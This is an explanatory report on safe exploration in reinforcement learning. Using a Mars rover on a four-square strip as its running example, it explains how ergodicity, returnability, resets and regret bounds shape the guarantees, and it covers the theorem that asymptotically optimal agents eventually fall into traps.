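# Ergodicity and returnability conditions in safe exploration guarantees

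## What do ergodicity, returnability and safe exploration mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot) learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent normally has to try an unfamiliar action to learn its effects. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn this way when some trials would do serious or permanent damage.

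*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) asks how an agent can learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. If one of two untried actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss, an agent with no other information can only guess which is which. So every theorem that promises safe exploration assumes something about the environment or about what the agent knows at the outset. Ergodicity and returnability are two of the main assumptions, and both concern whether the agent can return to earlier states.

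### A rover above a ledge

A rover exploring unmapped ground may be able to drop down a ledge unharmed but not climb back up. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) modelled the Mars Science Laboratory as stable on slopes of up to 45 degrees but able to climb only about 5 degrees without slipping, so it could descend many slopes that it could not climb back up. They also built a simpler model, a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The rover can move to any neighbouring square that is at most one level higher than its own, including any lower square. If it attempts a steeper climb, it stays where it is.

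A strip of four squares from that grid is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. From left to right, the squares are the base, the flat, the rim and the hollow, with heights 3, 3, 3 and 1. The rover can drive back and forth between the base, the flat and the rim. It can also drop from the rim into the hollow, but it can't climb back out because the rim is two levels up.

The strip is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has states (the square the rover stands on), actions (left and right), a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. Those probabilities are all 0 or 1 on the strip, but on real ground a wheel may slip, so the same action can lead to different states. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. For example,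 a policy that includes "right at the base, left at the flat" keeps the rover moving back and forth between those two squares forever.

Exploration means choosing actions for what they will reveal, beyond the reward the agent already expects from them. Many algorithms encourage this by adding a bonus for states or actions the agent has rarely tried. On the strip, this bonus gives the rover the wrong incentive, because after a few trips the hollow is the only square it has never visited and so has the largest bonus.

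The hollow is a trap, a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) bases its "irreversible outcome" on the same property. Being wrecked is also a trap, because the rover cannot leave that state. A trap need not be bad, since the hollow might contain interesting rock, but a catastrophe is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for an error that nothing done later can make up for, such as a self-driving car's crash, which it cannot offset by driving well afterwards.

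A reset is an outside intervention that puts the agent and its surroundings back in a starting state. This takes almost no effort in a simulator, but nobody is on Mars to lift the rover out of the hollow. In the model, a reset adds an arrow from the hollow to the base, so the hollow is no longer a trap. Plaut and colleagues therefore count periodic resets among the ways theorists assume that every error is recoverable.

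A small chance of falling into a trap matters if the agent takes it repeatedly, and averages can hide this. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better on average, earning about 89 points per trip compared with 80. But a robot that always takes it has only a 50% chance of surviving 69 trips, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. In economics, "ergodicity" means that the average over time equals the average over many parallel runs, as Peters explains in *The ergodicity problem in economics*. The direct route lacks this property. Ergodicity in this sense is different from the idea described next.

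### Which MDPs are ergodic?

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, they write, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". For an MDP whose transition probabilities are known, the condition reads:

$$\text{for all } s, s' \text{ there is a policy } \pi \text{ such that } \Pr(\text{reach } s' \mid \text{start in } s, \text{ follow } \pi) = 1.$$

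The strip fails because no policy leads from the hollow to the rim. It would pass if the floor of the hollow were raised from height 1 to height 2.

Textbooks use the word in an older and much stricter sense. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it. A chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and is also aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. A rover that shuttles between the base and the flat is at the base every second step, so its chain is periodic. For a whole MDP, Baumann and colleagues give the classical definition, which requires the states to form a single recurrent class under every deterministic stationary policy, meaning every fixed rule that always picks the same action in a given state. A recurrent class is a group of states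 that the chain never leaves once inside, and it keeps revisiting every state in the group.

Moldovan and Abbeel require that, for any location, some policy can take the rover there, whereas the textbook definition requires every policy to take it everywhere. The textbook definition rules out almost any terrain on which a vehicle can drive in circles, because a policy that keeps circling never reaches the rest of the terrain.

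Moldovan and Abbeel's property is called "communicating" in the literature on regret. The usual definition of that term requires only a policy that reaches the target with positive probability, but in a finite MDP the two properties are equivalent. If the agent tries to reach the target and ends up elsewhere, it can try again from there. Each attempt succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability $p$, so the chance of failing $k$ times in a row is at most $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

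*Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out the standard classes except multichain. Below, they are applied to the strip at its original heights and at two altered sets of heights.

| Label | Requirement | 3-3-3-1 (ledge) | 3-3-3-2 (rover can climb out) | 5-3-3-2 (base on a platform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (textbook "ergodic") | Every policy keeps revisiting every state | no | no | no |
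| Unichain | Every policy has exactly one recurrent class | no | no | no |
| Communicating ("ergodic" in Moldovan and Abbeel) | From each state, some policy leads to each other state | no | yes | no |
| Weakly communicating | As communicating, apart from states that every policy leaves for good | no | yes | yes |
| Multichain, strict sense | Some policy has two or more recurrent classes | yes | yes | yes |

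In the last row, with heights 3-3-3-2, no move is final, yet the strip is multichain. One policy shuttles between base and flat if the rover starts on the left, and between rim and hollow if it starts on the right. This policy has two recurrent classes, even though the rover could cross between them at any time. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) gives the general rule that a deterministic MDP is unichain only if every two loops share a state. Joining two unichain regions with a path in each direction therefore usually produces a multichain MDP. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives an even smaller example, in which adding one action that leaves the agent in place makes a unichain MDP multichain.

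Knowing whether an MDP is multichain in the strict sense therefore isn't enough to determine whether mistakes can be irreversible. But Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that researchers also use "multichain" loosely, for a general MDP with no assumed structure. Plaut and colleagues use it in a similarly loose way, for MDPs in which some states may be unreachable from others. From here on, this report uses "multichain" in Plaut and colleagues' sense and "ergodic" in Moldovan and Abbeel's.

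Weakly communicating MDPs are the intermediate case. At heights 5-3-3-2, the base is a lander's platform that the rover rolls off and can never get back onto. No policy could have avoided this irreversible step, so the agent has no decision there to get wrong. A weakly communicating MDP can still end badly, though. A slope on which every policy ends in the hollow is also weakly communicating, because the rover's choices don't affect where it finishes. Theorists still use the distinction. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove regret bounds for weakly communicating MDPs with constraints, and note that a key step of the proof may fail in multichain ones.

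### Harmless, reachable, returnable

All of these labels describe how the agent can move, not whether the places it moves through will damage it. If the hollow in the 3-3-3-2 strip contained corrosive dust, the strip would still be ergodic, but the rover would lose an instrument there.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) sets three separate requirements for any state the agent may visit: the state must be harmless in itself, the agent must be able to reach it safely, and the agent must be able to get back from it safely. Any two of these can hold without the third, though people don't usually distinguish them when they call a place "safe".

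- A hollow with a smooth, sunny floor is harmless, and the rover can reach it safely by dropping off the ledge. It cannot leave.
- A high shelf may be harmless and easy to leave by rolling down its gentle side. If the only way up is a gully steep enough to tip the rover over, the rover cannot reach it safely.
- A patch of corrosive dust on level ground is easy to drive into and easy to drive out of. The harm comes from being there.

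Both conditions about movement require a safe path, so a route back that crosses the corrosive patch does not count. A state is returnable to a given set of states if a path leads from it back to that set through safe states only. Turchetta and colleagues compute which states qualify by applying an operator repeatedly until the result stops changing.

Their experiment on a terrain model of Mars shows what happens when an algorithm drops one of the conditions. The map had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. One version of the algorithm enforced the safety threshold without checking that the rover could return, and the rover soon reached a state with no safe path onward. Another version checked for a way back but ignored the threshold. Its movement model assumed flat terrain, where every square is reachable from every other, so the rover drove across the edge of the crater and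 eventually attempted an unsafe move. The experiment used only one map and one simulated rover, but the failures follow from the definitions and would occur on any terrain with a one-way slope.

Bandit problems don't need the conditions about movement. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses among options, such as the settings of a controller, and can try any of them at any moment, so it can't get stuck. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) contrasts this with MDPs, where knowing that a state is harmless isn't enough, because the agent also needs safe routes in and out.

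Many methods guarantee safety only for the policy the agent ends up with, or only on average. Neither is enough when a single violation can break the machine, so a stronger standard requires safety at every step of learning. Suppose $g(s)$ is the safety value of state $s$ (for example, how far the ground is from being too steep) and $h$ is the lowest acceptable value. The agent must then keep $g(s_t) \ge h$ at all times $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. Moldovan and Abbeel use $\delta$ in the opposite sense: their $\delta$-safe policy is one from which the agent could get home with probability at least $\delta$ if recalled, so a higher $\delta$ is a stricter requirement.

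### How the theorems measure loss and extend knowledge

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, which may be the best possible policy or the one a human mentor would follow. In the version that Plaut and colleagues use,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^{m}, a_t^{m}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's states and actions, and the letter $m$ marks those of the mentor. Both begin in the same state and then go their own ways. An algorithm has "no regret" in the jargon if this quantity grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the loss per step tends to zero.

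Regret depends heavily on where the reference policy starts. Suppose the three upper squares give one point per step and the hollow gives nothing. A rover starts on the rim and drops into the hollow on its first move, while the mentor stays on the upper squares. By the formula above, the rover's regret is $T-1$, close to the maximum. Some papers instead evaluate the reference policy on the states the agent has actually reached. The rover then has no further regret after it lands, because every policy earns nothing in the hollow. A hasty reader of the theorem could miss which convention it uses.

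The remaining tools deal with the obstacle at the start, judging a place before going there. All of them assume that nearby places are alike. The plainest is the Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast a function can change with distance:

$$|g(s) - g(s')| \le L \, d(s, s'),$$

with $d$ the distance between two states. Say the rover knows that its present square is at least 6 units above the threshold and that $L$ is 2 units per metre. Then everything within 3 metres meets the threshold, and the rover can certify it unseen. If the true constant is 4, the certificate is good for only 1.5 metres, and any square between 1.5 and 3 metres may be unsafe although the rover has passed it. The proof has no way of noticing the error. It takes $L$ as given.

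A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Its user chooses a kernel, a function $k(s,s')$ that expresses how closely the values at two states go together. After some noisy measurements the GP yields a prediction $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state, visited or not, and from these a confidence interval:

$$\mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s).$$

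The subscript $t-1$ means "given the measurements so far", and $\beta_t$ sets how conservative the interval is. The interval is narrow near measured squares and wide far from them. A state counts as safe when the lower end of its interval clears the threshold $h$. GPs are convenient for this, but other estimators also work. Murali and colleagues replace the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes far less computation to update. Their method still needs a known Lipschitz constant, a safe starting set and checks on reachability and return.

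How large must $\beta_t$ be for the interval to be trustworthy? That depends on how irregular the true function is, and the usual yardstick is the RKHS norm. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. Its members are weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps, $g = \sum_i \alpha_i k(s_i, \cdot)$, and limits of such sums. The assumption is that the norm stays below a known bound $B$:

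$$\|g\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(s_i, s_j)} \le B.$$

Smooth, gentle functions have a small norm, and functions with tall, closely packed bumps of alternating sign have a large one. A larger $B$ means wider intervals. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that setting $B$ too high makes the agent overcautious, while setting it too low may lead it to explore unsafely.

The assumptions "the terrain is a draw from this GP" and "the terrain has bounded norm" conflict. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) explains that a random draw from a GP is rougher than the functions in the matching RKHS and, under fairly general conditions, lies outside that space with probability one. The two approaches still share much of their mathematics, and *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) is a monograph on the connections. The choice between them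 changes what a safety guarantee means. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that under a norm bound, the proof makes no probabilistic assumption about the function, which could even have been picked by an adversary. The failure probability $\delta$ then covers bad luck with measurement noise, but not the chance that the terrain is rougher than the norm bound $B$ allows.

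These tools let an agent extend what it knows, but they require some initial knowledge and do not tell the agent whether it can get back. Three conditions therefore need examining: ergodicity, a safe seed set and a certified way back. Ergodicity is a property of the environment that does not depend on what the agent does. In an ergodic environment, the agent cannot get stuck permanently, though it can still come to harm. A safe seed set is a collection of states or decisions that someone has established to be safe before exploration begins. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" for an agent that does not start in a safe location. A certified way back is a proof that the agent can return through safe states, which it must work out during exploration, before it enters new ground.

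## Why do standard exploration guarantees assume that every mistake can be undone?

Ergodicity entered exploration theory through a family of algorithms that learn by trying every action that might turn out well. Their proofs add up the reward lost in those trials. As long as each bad trial loses a limited amount, the total becomes small relative to the reward the agent goes on to earn. If a trial leads into a trap the agent can't escape, the loss has no such limit. Moldovan and Abbeel complained in 2012 that researchers present ergodicity as a "harmless technical assumption", although few problems of practical interest satisfy it.

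### Optimism sends the rover over the ledge

The algorithms share a principle called optimism under uncertainty: where the agent lacks data, it assumes the best that could still be true. Researchers had used this for years as a handy trick before Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave it a formal justification. They stated their algorithm, R-MAX, for two-player games. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) contains the version for an ordinary MDP, which works like this:

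1. The agent knows the largest reward that any step can pay. It builds a model of the environment with one extra, imaginary state that pays this maximum forever, and it assumes that every untried action leads there.
2. It computes the best policy for the next $T$ steps in the model and follows it.
3. Once it has taken an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the rosy assumption with the frequencies it has observed, and computes a new policy.

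The proof considers two cases. If the policy that looks best in the model keeps to well-tested actions, the model is accurate for those actions, so the policy is close to the best in reality too. Otherwise, the policy has a fair chance of reaching an action the agent doesn't know well, and the agent learns something from trying it. The second case can't go on forever, because there are only so many actions to learn about. After a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the agent's average reward comes within a small margin of the best achievable by any policy whose own average reward settles within about $T$ steps.

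R-MAX now controls the rover on the four-square strip with heights 3-3-3-1. The rover gets half a point per step on the upper squares and nothing in the hollow, but R-MAX is told only that no square gives more than one point per step. After enough driving back and forth, the rover has tested every move on the upper squares except the drop from the rim. In R-MAX's model, that untested move leads to one point per step forever, so the rover drops into the hollow.

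A rover can also end up in the hollow without optimism. R-MAX improves on an algorithm called E³, which Kearns and Singh (2002) described in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. In a state it doesn't know well, an E³ agent takes the action it has tried least often there. The rim offers two actions, one of which leads into the hollow, so an E³ rover enters the hollow by its second visit to the rim.

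Both theorems hold on the strip. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. On the strip that state is the hollow, where every policy earns nothing, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of about zero, which the stranded rover achieves. Kearns and Singh use the same definition when they extend their results to multichain MDPs.

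Brafman and Tennenholtz call this assumption "the only reasonable choice". They imagine a state with one good action, where any other action leads somewhere of very low value. A learner with no prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the good action, and can find it only by trying the others and coming back to compare. They conclude that their results are "primarily interesting" in games where every state is reachable from every other under any fixed strategies, which is ergodicity in the strict textbook sense.

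### The diameter puts a price on a mistake

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the cost of a mistake a number. The diameter $D$ of an MDP is the expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

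A finite MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating, which is what this report calls ergodic.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, applies optimism more carefully than R-MAX. It estimates every reward and transition probability, with a margin of error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ trials. Any MDP that fits within all the margins counts as plausible. UCRL2 picks the plausible MDP in which the agent could earn the most, follows the best policy for that MDP, and recomputes once it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. For an action it has never tried, the margins allow any reward and any transition probabilities, so one of the plausible MDPs has a large reward at the bottom of the ledge and an easy way back up.

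With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps satisfies

$$T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\le\; 34\, D\, S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\rho^*$ is the best possible long-run average reward. In a communicating MDP, $\rho^*$ is the same from every starting state. The right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so the loss per step goes to zero.

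The proof uses the diameter $D$ in one inequality. Let $u(s)$ be the most reward the agent could expect over the next $i$ steps from state $s$, by its own optimistic estimate. Jaksch and colleagues show that the values $u(s)$ for different states never differ by more than $D$. This holds because, from the worse of two states, the agent could travel to the better one in at most $D$ steps on average and then act as if it had started there. The journey forfeits at most $D$ points, so the worse state's value is at most $D$ lower.

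A wrong estimate of where an action leads adds at most the size of the error times the spread in values to the regret. The error is roughly $\sqrt{S/N}$ and the spread is at most $D$. Summing $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $T$ steps and $SA$ combinations of state and action gives about $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying this by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the main part of the bound. If some state has no way back, the travel argument no longer limits the spread, which can then grow with every extra step the agent looks ahead.

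A two-state example shows this dependence. The agent earns one point per step on the surface, where it can stay or step into a pit. In the pit it earns nothing, and on each step it climbs out with probability $p$, whatever action it takes. Getting in takes one step and getting out takes $1/p$ steps on average, so $D = 1/p$. The table gives the bound for $S = 2$, $A = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Chance of climbing out per step | Diameter | Average cost of one fall | Bound on regret over a trillion steps | Steps before the bound drops below $T$ |
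|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.1$ | 10 | 10 points | 5.3 billion | about 18 million |
| $p = 0.001$ | 1,000 | 1,000 points | 530 billion | about 270 billion |
| $p = 0$ | infinite | all future reward | none | never |

The last column matters because no agent can lose more than $T$ points in $T$ steps, so a bound above $T$ guarantees nothing. At $p = 0$ the bound never guarantees anything. The left-hand side of the inequality also has to be redefined in that case, because $\rho^*$ depends on where the agent starts: it is 1 on the surface and 0 in the pit.

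The numbers are pessimistic, since the constant 34 comes from a worst-case analysis. But Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, given at least ten states, ten actions and a long enough run, some MDP of diameter $D$ causes an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. So the true worst-case dependence on the diameter lies between $\sqrt{D}$ and $D$, and no algorithm can remove this dependence without further assumptions.

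### Resets do the same job

Suppose the pit has no way out, but an operator lifts the agent back to the surface every 50 steps. The agent then loses at most 50 points per fall, whatever it does, and the total loss can be limited just as it can with a diameter of 50. If the operator instead came at random, with probability 0.02 on each step, the reset would be exactly equivalent to a pit exit with $p = 0.02$.

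Theorists have long relied on the assumption that mistakes can be undone. Kearns and Singh describe earlier work by Fiechter in which the agent can press a "reset" button at any moment to return to a starting state, and they note that this makes learning easier. Much reinforcement learning research still divides the agent's experience into episodes that begin afresh.

A regret bound of this kind includes the reward lost within each episode but not the resources needed for the reset. If the pit represents a wrecked rover, an algorithm can wreck many rovers and still have low regret, as long as each episode starts with a new one.

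### What TUCRL allows in "non-communicating" MDPs

The well-known paper *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) appears to do without the assumption. According to the abstract, its algorithm, TUCRL, explores efficiently "in any finite Markov Decision Process" without prior knowledge. This would solve the rover's problem if it covered MDPs with traps.

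The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a communicating part of the MDP. For multichain MDPs, Fruit and colleagues restate this assumption as a requirement that the starting state be accessible from every state the agent can reach. A trap that the agent could enter violates this condition. States outside the communicating part are allowed only if the agent can never reach them.

On the strip with heights 3-3-3-1, the rover can reach the hollow but can't return, so the theorem does not apply. At heights 5-3-3-2, where the base is a lander's platform, whether the theorem applies depends on where the rover starts. If it starts on the flat, it can never reach the platform, and the theorem applies. If it starts on the platform, it can't return after leaving, so the theorem does not apply. Fruit and colleagues list this last case as an open question.

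These unreachable states come from careless modelling. In the video game Breakout, a wall of bricks with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but no sequence of shots produces it from a full wall. In a standard taxi-driving test problem, 100 of the 500 states are impossible to reach. An optimistic algorithm assumes that such states give the maximum reward and that some untested combination of moves leads to them, so it keeps searching. In the taxi experiments of 2018, the regret of the older algorithm UCRL grew in proportion to time when the impossible states were present, while TUCRL learned normally.

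TUCRL avoids the endless search by temporarily ruling out transitions it has never observed. If the agent has taken an action more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$ without reaching an unvisited state, the algorithm treats a transition from that action to an unvisited state as impossible. The threshold rises with $t$, so the agent later resumes the search, then stops again when the count exceeds the new threshold.

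Fruit and colleagues use a family of two-state problems to show why an agent can't settle once and for all whether a state is reachable. The agent starts in a state where one action earns an average of half a point per step. The other action leads, with an unknown probability $\varepsilon$, to a state where it can earn a full point per step. The diameter is $1/\varepsilon$, or infinite if $\varepsilon = 0$. After any finite number of failures, the agent can't tell an impossible transition from a very rare one. They prove that no algorithm can both find the better state in reasonable time for every positive $\varepsilon$ and keep its regret growth logarithmic when $\varepsilon$ is zero. If the agent is to find the better state for every positive $\varepsilon$, it has to keep testing forever, which adds a growing but manageable amount of regret.

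In that example, testing is harmless because each try loses only half a point. Testing a ledge with the same persistence could end in a fall that the agent can't undo.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that no algorithm can cope with traps without extra assumptions. The agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

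A proof of this uses two worlds. In both, the starting state gives no reward. In the first world, action 1 leads to Heaven, which gives one point per step, and action 2 leads to Hell, which gives nothing. In the second world, the two destinations are swapped. A third action, "wait", leaves the agent where it is.

Run the same learner in both worlds, and if it makes random choices, give it the same random numbers in each. As long as it waits, it sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it ever leaves the start, it leaves at the same step and by the same action. One copy then arrives in Heaven and the other in Hell. Over $T$ steps the two copies together earn at most $T-1$ points. An agent that knew its world would earn $T-1$ points in each, so

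$$\text{Regret}_1(T) + \text{Regret}_2(T) \;\ge\; 2(T-1) - (T-1) = T-1.$$

At least one of the two regrets is therefore $(T-1)/2$ or more. The loss per step doesn't shrink, however long the agent runs and however much it computes. Waiting doesn't help, because the starting state carries no information about which world the agent is in, and choosing by coin toss only splits the loss evenly between the two worlds. An agent that starts with a strong belief about which world it is in will do well if the belief is right and lose everything if it is wrong, but it didn't learn that belief by exploring.

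Hutter generalizes this point in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. He calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. The class of ergodic MDPs has such a policy, but the class made up of the two worlds above does not. Hutter also proves that if a finite or countable class has any self-optimizing policy, then a Bayesian agent that puts some prior weight on every environment in the class is self-optimizing too. The class of environments therefore determines whether any learner can succeed.

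Any guarantee of high reward must drop at least one assumption of the impossibility proof. One way is to allow a path out of Hell or a reset, so that an agent that lands there can make up its loss. Plaut and colleagues group the other options into prior knowledge, such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophe, and outside help. Their own positive theorem relies on a mentor.

### Judging the agent from where it now stands

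Some definitions of regret also preserve the theorem by weakening it, scoring the agent only from the states it has actually reached. Plaut and colleagues count this among the ways of assuming that errors are recoverable, since an agent that enters Hell is then judged only against what it could achieve from there and can still satisfy the guarantee.

For discounted rewards, Kearns and Singh ask only that, after a reasonable time, the agent has a policy that is nearly optimal from its current state. They chose this standard because discounting makes each step count for slightly less than the one before, so the early steps carry the most weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, and later performance can't make up for what is lost in them. When success is measured by a long-run average, the early steps matter less and less as the run gets longer,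 so a learner can recover from what they call its "youthful mistakes". They offer the same standard as one option for multichain MDPs.

Jaksch and colleagues point out that the two ways of scoring can give very different results. If the discount factor is zero, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret along its own path, even though it may never go near the states with good rewards.

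Asymptotic optimality is the version of this standard that has lasted. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent that jumps into a trap counts as asymptotically optimal, because it is optimal given a history that ends inside the trap. It gives this flaw as one reason theorists usually assume ergodic environments.

The weaker standard leads back to the stronger one if the environment satisfies an assumption that *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) calls recoverability. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has followed the worst possible policy until now can regain most of the value that was available by switching to the best one. Under this assumption, regret can grow more slowly than time. In general environments without this property, worst-case regret is linear because of traps.

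Recoverability depends on both the environment and how far ahead the agent looks. Weakly communicating environments with finitely many states are recoverable if the agent's horizon keeps growing with time, but not under ordinary geometric discounting, which keeps the horizon fixed. An agent that cares only about roughly the next 100 steps will treat a mistake that takes 1,000 steps to undo as a nearly total loss, even though it can be undone.

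### Trying everything, including the fatal thing

Unlike low regret, asymptotic optimality is achievable even in environments with traps, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that achieving it is dangerous. Their setting is much broader than MDPs. It covers any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate from the history so far, including environments that change over time, contain traps, or never return to an earlier state.

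Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the best achievable value from the same history. The policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

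Both values start from the agent's own history, so this is the forgiving standard that a trapped agent meets.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The environment can still give the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't give nearly the maximum on nearly every step within the agent's horizon. Most real-world environments seem to satisfy this assumption.

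Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point after which it is inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if recognisable opportunities keep arising in which a fixed plan would bring it about with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. It is inaccessible once those opportunities have run out. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the two outcomes "destroyed" and "incapacitated".

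The core of the proof is the Try Everything lemma: for any plan that a computer could follow, any length of time $m$, and any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, the agent will carry out the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

The argument starts with a one-step plan, "when at the rim, drive over it". Suppose somebody always hauls the rover back up if it survives, so that it returns to the rim again and again, but it drives over exactly three times in its life. A second environment matches the real one until the rover has driven over the rim four times, and from then on gives the maximum reward forever. A program could compute this second environment, so the agent's guarantee has to hold in it.

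In the second environment, after the third drive, the rover is one move from paradise each time it comes to the rim, so the best achievable value at those moments is 1. The rover never makes that move, so it sees exactly what it would see in the real environment, and by No Heaven its value there stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between the best value and the rover's value therefore does not shrink to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument applies to any finite number of drives, so the rover can never stop making them.

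The argument extends to longer plans by induction. Suppose the agent carries out the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often but completes the $m$-th step only finitely many times. Then the same kind of paradise can be constructed so that it is reached by taking that last step.

The theorem follows from the lemma. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, and by the lemma the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. Its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts.

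Requiring a weaker kind of optimality helps only slightly. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to close the gap on average over time, so it may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. For such an agent, Cohen and colleagues prove the lemma only for situations that occur regularly, meaning on a fraction of all steps that doesn't fade to zero. The event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Suppose the rover passes a cliff only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It passes the cliff infinitely many times, but the fraction of steps spent there shrinks to zero, so the weak theorem doesn't imply that the rover must go over. The theorem does apply to a cliff that the rover passes every hundred steps.

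Cohen and colleagues discuss three known agents that meet one of the two standards. One is a version of Thompson sampling, which draws a random hypothesis about the environment, acts on it for a while and then draws again. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from it. All three satisfy the lemma even if No Heaven fails. In a small experiment, approximate versions of the three agents explored a ten-by-ten grid until they fell into traps. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which deducted 30 points per step forever.

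The result is more striking than the well-known observation that low-regret algorithms fall into traps, because it shows that asymptotically optimal agents fall into them too, even though they meet a weaker requirement. Low regret requires an agent to do as well as it could have done from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality requires only that it eventually do as well as it can from where it is.

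### How far does the theorem reach?

The word "incapacitated" may be too strong for the theorem's second outcome, which covers every case in which opportunities for destruction run out, including a world that never contained any. A chess program can't destroy itself by playing chess, and Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call it incapacitated. Their argument is about capable agents in the real world, which could use almost any tool to destroy themselves, so losing every means of self-destruction would be a severe loss of ability. That is plausible for a person or an autopilot, but less obviously true of an agent that has moved to a safe place where it can still do useful work.

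The theorem also sets no upper limit on the time before destruction or inaccessibility occurs. One or the other occurs with probability 1, but it could take longer than any period the agent's builders care about.

The most important assumption is how little the agent knows about its environment. The constructed paradise opens after the fourth drive over the rim, for no reason, and the proof requires the agent to take that possibility seriously. Cohen and colleagues state that their results apply to an agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". An agent that knows it is in an MDP with fixed transition probabilities, or that has a reliable map, can dismiss the possibility that the ledge will behave differently on the fourth attempt. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict results that guarantee safe exploration on the basis of smoothness or known dynamics.

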